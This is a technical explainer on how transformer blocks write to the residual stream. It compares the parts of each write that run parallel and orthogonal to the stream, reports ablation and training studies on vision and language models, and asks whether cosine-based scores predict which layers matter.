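In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point and measured changes only at later positions, so any effect had to reach those positions through attention. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the late layers refine the current prediction and do not compute intermediate results that later tokens can use.

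For each pair of layers, they report the largest change over all positions and prompts, because some layers may be needed only rarely. A layer therefore scores highly even if it matters for only one token, so the result is compatible with Lad and colleagues' finding that skipping a middle layer does little harm overall.

Late layers may influence each other weakly because their writes have a small relative norm, more than because of the writes' direction. A write with a small relative norm hardly changes the stream's direction, and so hardly changes the next block's input. The Qwen3 models have cosine curves that resemble Llama's, but their relative norms fall less in the later layers. Their early and late layers also differ less in influence, as expected if relative norm drives the difference. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from so few models.

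Csordás and colleagues also looked for direct connections between layers by subtracting one layer's write from the input of each later layer separately, without passing the resulting changes on. Strong effects were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, which were not always adjacent. In Qwen3 32B, a single layer moved most of the information from earlier layers to later tokens. The importance of an early write can therefore depend on one much later layer that reads it, and comparing the write with its incoming stream cannot reveal this.

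### How a write changes the choice between two tokens

The final prediction depends on how far the residual stream points towards each token's output vector, which is the token's row in the output matrix. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the final normalization and the output matrix together the model's "linear readout", although normalization is not strictly linear.

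Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the output vectors of two competing tokens. In a model with RMSNorm and learned scale $g$, the difference between their logits is

$$z_A - z_B = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;\delta \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \delta = g \odot (u_A - u_B)$$

where $h$ is the final stream and $d$ is its number of dimensions. The direction $\delta$ separates the two tokens. If the stream moves along $\delta$, token A gains on token B, and if the stream moves at right angles to both $\delta$ and itself, the choice between them hardly changes.

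An example model has three dimensions, a learned scale of 1 in each, and only two tokens, "tea" and "coffee", with output vectors (0, 8, 0) and (0, −8, 0). Just before the last block writes, the stream is (10, −0.5, 0), which gives "tea" a probability of 20%. The table shows the result of five possible writes.

| Write | Cosine with the stream | Relative norm | Probability of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
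| (0, 1, 0) | −0.05 | 0.10 | 80% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 20% |
| (5, −0.25, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 20% |
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.93 | 0.32 | 74% |
| (−3, 1, 0) | −0.96 | 0.32 | 88% |

The top two writes have the same length and almost the same cosine, but only one changes the prediction. The longest write has no effect because it is exactly parallel to the stream, so it changes only the stream's length, which the final normalization removes. The last two writes both make "tea" the likely answer because both add 1 along the second coordinate, even though one would look like strong amplification and the other like strong suppression.

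For a small write by the last block, the change in the logit difference is approximately

$$\Delta(z_A - z_B) \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\;\delta \cdot m_\perp}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Only the orthogonal part $m_\perp$ appears in this formula, and its effect depends on how much of it lies along $\delta$. The cosine limits the change to at most $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert\, r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, but this limit is weak. Compared with an orthogonal write of the same length, a cosine of ±0.1 lowers the maximum by 0.5%, and a cosine of ±0.5 by 13%.

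An earlier block also affects the prediction through the blocks that follow it. For this effect, the relevant direction is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the stream at that depth, which one backward pass computes. The parallel part can matter here, because later writes change the direction of a longer stream less.

### Removing one part of each write from a trained model

A trained model might depend on the parallel parts of its writes even though normalization hides them from the next block. To test this, He and colleagues replaced each write with

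$$\tilde{m} = s_\parallel\, \alpha h + s_\perp\, m_\perp$$

and left the model's weights unchanged. Setting $s_\parallel = 0$ removes the parallel part, $s_\perp = 0$ removes the orthogonal part, and setting both to 1 leaves the write as it was.

When the change was applied to all layers of Qwen3-1.7B, removing the orthogonal parts raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by tens of thousands for attention blocks and by millions for MLP blocks. Perplexity was much less sensitive to changes in the parallel parts, although it was more sensitive for MLP blocks than for attention blocks. It rose quickly when $s_\parallel$ for the MLP blocks went below 0 or above 1.

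In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel parts of the MLP writes raised the loss on web text by 0.12, which is an increase in perplexity of about 12%. Removing the orthogonal parts raised the loss by 15.96. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12, so the altered model did much worse than chance.

The two edits remove very different amounts, which makes this contrast less surprising. For the attention blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, the parallel part averaged 25% of the write's length (equal to the average absolute residual cosine similarity) and 9% of its squared length. Removing the orthogonal part therefore deletes about 91% of the squared length and leaves the block unable to change the stream's direction.

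A fairer test would remove equal lengths from the parallel and orthogonal parts. Setting $s_\perp$ to about 0.74 would change the attention writes by roughly as much as removing their parallel parts. He et al. report that perplexity rises steeply even when $s_\perp$ is only slightly different from 1, which suggests that the orthogonal part would still matter more in such a test.

#### The cost of removing the parallel part

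Removing the parallel parts of attention writes lowered accuracy on seven standard tests of common sense and reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

| Change to the attention blocks | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| Remove the part parallel to the stream | 59.2% | 70.7% |
| Remove the part parallel to the token's own value | 53.4% | 63.4% |
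| Same, but keep the token's message to itself | 60.1% | 73.3% |

The drops of 2.4 and 2.7 points are approximate because the second row had its own baseline. They also vary across tests. In the smaller model, accuracy fell about six points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and rose one point on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

The last two rows concern a decomposition inside the attention block that uses a value vector as its reference, whereas residual cosine similarity uses the stream. Each head mixes value vectors, one from each token it attends to, before the block maps the result back to the stream. He et al. split this mixture into a part parallel to the current token's own value vector and a part perpendicular to it.

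A token usually attends partly to itself, and that contribution lies exactly along its own value vector. An edit that kept this contribution preserved most of the accuracy. On Qwen3-0.6B, that edit changed the attention output by 49% of its length, about twice as much as removing the part parallel to the residual stream. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

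Even the gentler edit lowers performance on long texts. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks fell from 86.9% to 75.6% with 4,000 tokens of context, and from 79.3% to 62.0% with 12,000. Keeping half of the parallel part prevented most of the loss, with scores of 86.7% at 4,000 tokens and 76.9% at 12,000.

A trained model may depend on the parallel parts of its blocks' writes because their small effects multiply from block to block. If each of 30 blocks has a parallel coefficient of −0.03, removing the parallel parts leaves the original contents of the stream about 2.5 times as large as they would otherwise be, so later writes change the stream's direction less.

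The experiments support the view that the orthogonal part of a write accounts for most of a block's effect in a trained model, but they don't justify treating the parallel part as unimportant, especially in MLP blocks.

### Training without the parallel part

A model that learned with parallel parts may depend on them even if it could have learned equally well without them. Oh and colleagues tested this in image-recognition networks by discarding the parallel part throughout training:

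$$h_{\text{new}} = h + m_\perp$$

The block still computes its full output, but the network adds only the part at right angles to the stream. This change raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B from 73.27% to 77.05% on ImageNet-1k, a standard dataset of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The smaller ViT-S improved from 70.76% to 72.53%.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, for these transformers and for ResNetV2 networks, which use convolutions instead of attention.

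| Network | Ordinary updates | Orthogonal updates |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.92% | 73.86% |
| ViT-B | 68.25% | 75.07% |
| ResNetV2-18 | 77.67% | 77.87% |
| ResNetV2-34 | 78.92% | 78.97% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 77.90% | 77.43% |
| ResNetV2-101 | 77.72% | 78.50% |

With ordinary updates, the larger ViT-B did worse than ViT-S, so the training recipe probably suited it poorly and left more room for improvement. When each method used the best of five learning rates, the gains for ViT-S shrank to about half a point on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100.

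The gains in the ResNets were small or absent, and one disappeared after a minor change to the network. On TinyImageNet, orthogonal updates raised ResNetV2-34's accuracy from 64.61% to 65.46%. Oh and colleagues noticed that the last block's outputs grew very large late in training. Adding a LayerNorm just before the classifier limited this growth, and accuracy was then 65.88% with ordinary updates and 65.83% with orthogonal ones.

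#### What ordinary training does to the parallel part

Oh and colleagues also tracked the two parts of each block's output while ViT-S trained on TinyImageNet. With ordinary updates, the squared length of the parallel part typically fell after an early turning point and settled at a low level, most clearly in the deeper blocks. They interpret this as the network learning to suppress the parallel part.

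But the orthogonal part also shrank under ordinary training, so the parallel part may have shrunk partly because the outputs got shorter. A shift towards new directions would require the parallel share of the output to fall, which the squared cosine would measure directly.

With orthogonal updates, the parallel part of the block's output stayed the same or grew, although the network never added it to the stream. Cosines measured before the projection would therefore rise even though the network's actual writes are orthogonal. Measuring those writes requires recording the output after the projection.

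In another experiment, the researchers let each block learn a single number $\lambda$ that rescales the stream:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda)h + m$$

Each $\lambda$ started at 0. During training, it became negative in the MLP blocks and stayed near zero or became slightly positive in the attention blocks. Oh and colleagues see the negative values as further evidence that training suppresses the parallel part. However, the result also shows that networks use control over the stream's length when they have it, and that MLP and attention blocks use it differently. The same $\lambda$ applies to every input, so it cannot make each individual write orthogonal.

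The benefit of orthogonal updates seems to come mainly from early training. Oh and colleagues trained ViT-S for 300 epochs with one kind of update and then for 300 with the same or the other kind, restarting the optimizer in between. On TinyImageNet, the accuracies were:

| Updates in the first 300 epochs | Updates in the last 300 epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 53.24% |
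| Ordinary | Orthogonal | 52.14% |
| Orthogonal | Ordinary | 54.58% |
| Orthogonal | Orthogonal | 53.88% |

Starting training with orthogonal updates helped on all three datasets tested, but switching a trained network to them gave no consistent improvement. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, allowing the parallel part again in the second half of training worked best. The parallel part may therefore slow early learning but still be useful later.

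#### Language models

He and colleagues trained GPT-style language models from scratch with the parallel part of each attention write removed and the MLP writes unchanged. Validation loss was lower than with ordinary training at 296, 436 and 528 million parameters. In larger models, average accuracy on six tests rose from 58.5% to 58.8% at 1.4 billion parameters and from 60.2% to 60.9% at 2.7 billion.

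These accuracy gains are small compared with the variation in individual tests. On BoolQ, the ordinary model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 61.2%, almost four points below the one with 1.4 billion. A change that large on one test moves the average by more than half a point. The lower validation losses are more convincing, and at least the models did not need these parallel parts to learn well.

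Removing the part parallel to the token's own value vector during training produced larger gains, of 0.7 and 1.5 points. The same edit had lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points in models that were already trained. A model can therefore learn to work without a component even when removing it after training would badly damage the model.

Figliolia and Millidge removed the part parallel to the stream from both attention and MLP updates in their norm-agnostic models, which store the stream's length and direction separately. They first tried to make each layer's influence independent of the stream's length by multiplying its output by that length. Training became highly unstable because outputs often pointed strongly along the stream early on. Each layer then multiplied the stream's length by a factor above 1, and these factors compounded over the layers.

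The final design subtracts the mean from each output, removes the part parallel to the stream, and rescales what remains to a fixed length. The layer then multiplies the result by a learned maximum and by an input-dependent number between 0 and 1, which together set how far the stream turns.

They compared this design with ordinary mixture-of-experts models that use 150 million of their 900 million parameters per token. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens. The norm-agnostic models had lower training loss at all five depths, from 18 to 40 layers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. At 22 layers, the loss was 2.337 instead of 2.355. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 50.8% to 51.7% at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40 layers, but results on the other tests were mixed.

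This comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from removing the parallel part. The new design also controls the size of every update, so a growing stream no longer weakens the later layers, and this alone could explain the gain. The models also have no final normalization, so the stream's length changes how sharp the predicted probabilities are. Comparing the full design with a version that keeps the parallel part would separate these explanations, but the first attempt was unstable, which suggests that such a version would need another way to limit growth.

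All three studies support the claim that networks can train well without at least some of their parallel parts. The evidence is strongest for small vision transformers and for attention blocks in language models. The only evidence for MLP blocks in language models comes from the norm-agnostic models, which also differ in several other ways.

### Does a low cosine mark a useful block?

These experiments compare two parts of the same write, not blocks with different cosines, so they don't show that blocks with low cosines are more useful. A lower cosine means a larger share of the write is orthogonal, but the orthogonal part's length also depends on the length of the write. A block with a cosine of 0.3 still has an orthogonal part 95% as long as its write. If that block writes vectors twice as long as those of a block with a cosine of 0, it adds nearly twice as much in orthogonal directions.

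In networks with purely orthogonal updates, every block has a cosine of 0, but blocks can still turn the stream by different amounts. Figliolia and Millidge used these differences to decide which layers to skip for each token. Their models can calculate how far a layer would turn the stream before running the layer, and they skip it when that turn is a small fraction of the layer's maximum.

With a target of skipping 40% of the updates, the 22-layer model's loss rose by 0.039. An ordinary model that used a separate learned rule to skip layers ended up 0.106 above the 22-layer model's loss without skipping, although 0.019 of that gap was present when neither model skipped. The size of the turn was therefore a useful guide to which updates to skip, but the models had trained with skipping and could adapt to it, and each skipped layer still added a fixed learned vector.

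In ordinary trained models, how far a layer turns the residual stream predicts its importance much less well. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested a common score for choosing layers to remove, 1 minus the cosine between a layer's input and its output. That cosine compares two states of the stream, so it differs from residual cosine similarity, and for small writes it depends mainly on the write's norm relative to the stream's.

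Researchers removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They did not test the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important. Removing layers that changed the residual stream's direction more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. In OLMo, the change in direction accounted for only about 2% of the variance in accuracy change.

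The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because many of the errors are small and random guessing among 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. But the errors were substantial in 53.6% of cases. Layer 16 of OLMo, for example, seemed unimportant by this score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%.

A layer's importance also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of math problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on the math problems by about 25%. The similarity scores changed little between datasets, so they could not show these differences.

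Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that a layer can be essential even if it turns the stream by an arbitrarily small amount. For any dataset with distinct inputs, they constructed a transformer that answers every example correctly but gets every example wrong if its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer makes a tiny change, which later layers amplify. The other layers score higher because they make large changes in directions that do not affect the answer.

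This construction is a counterexample to the suggestion by He and colleagues that a layer is safe to remove when the orthogonal part of its write is very small. Such a layer may often be safe to remove, but a small orthogonal part does not guarantee it.

*PCC* (2026), a paper on removing layers from language models, raises a different objection, that the cosine between a layer's input and output is an insufficient measure because it ignores differences in length. In a pre-norm model, this matters less than ignoring what later blocks read, since normalization removes a pure change in length from the next block's input.

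No one seems to have run the same test on residual cosine similarity. It would require removing each block separately and comparing the loss of accuracy with the block's cosine, measured relative to a shuffled baseline. The comparison should also control for relative norm and depth, because both change along with the cosine in Llama 3.1 70B. A simple correlation across that model's layers could make the cosine look predictive even if it added no information beyond norm and depth.
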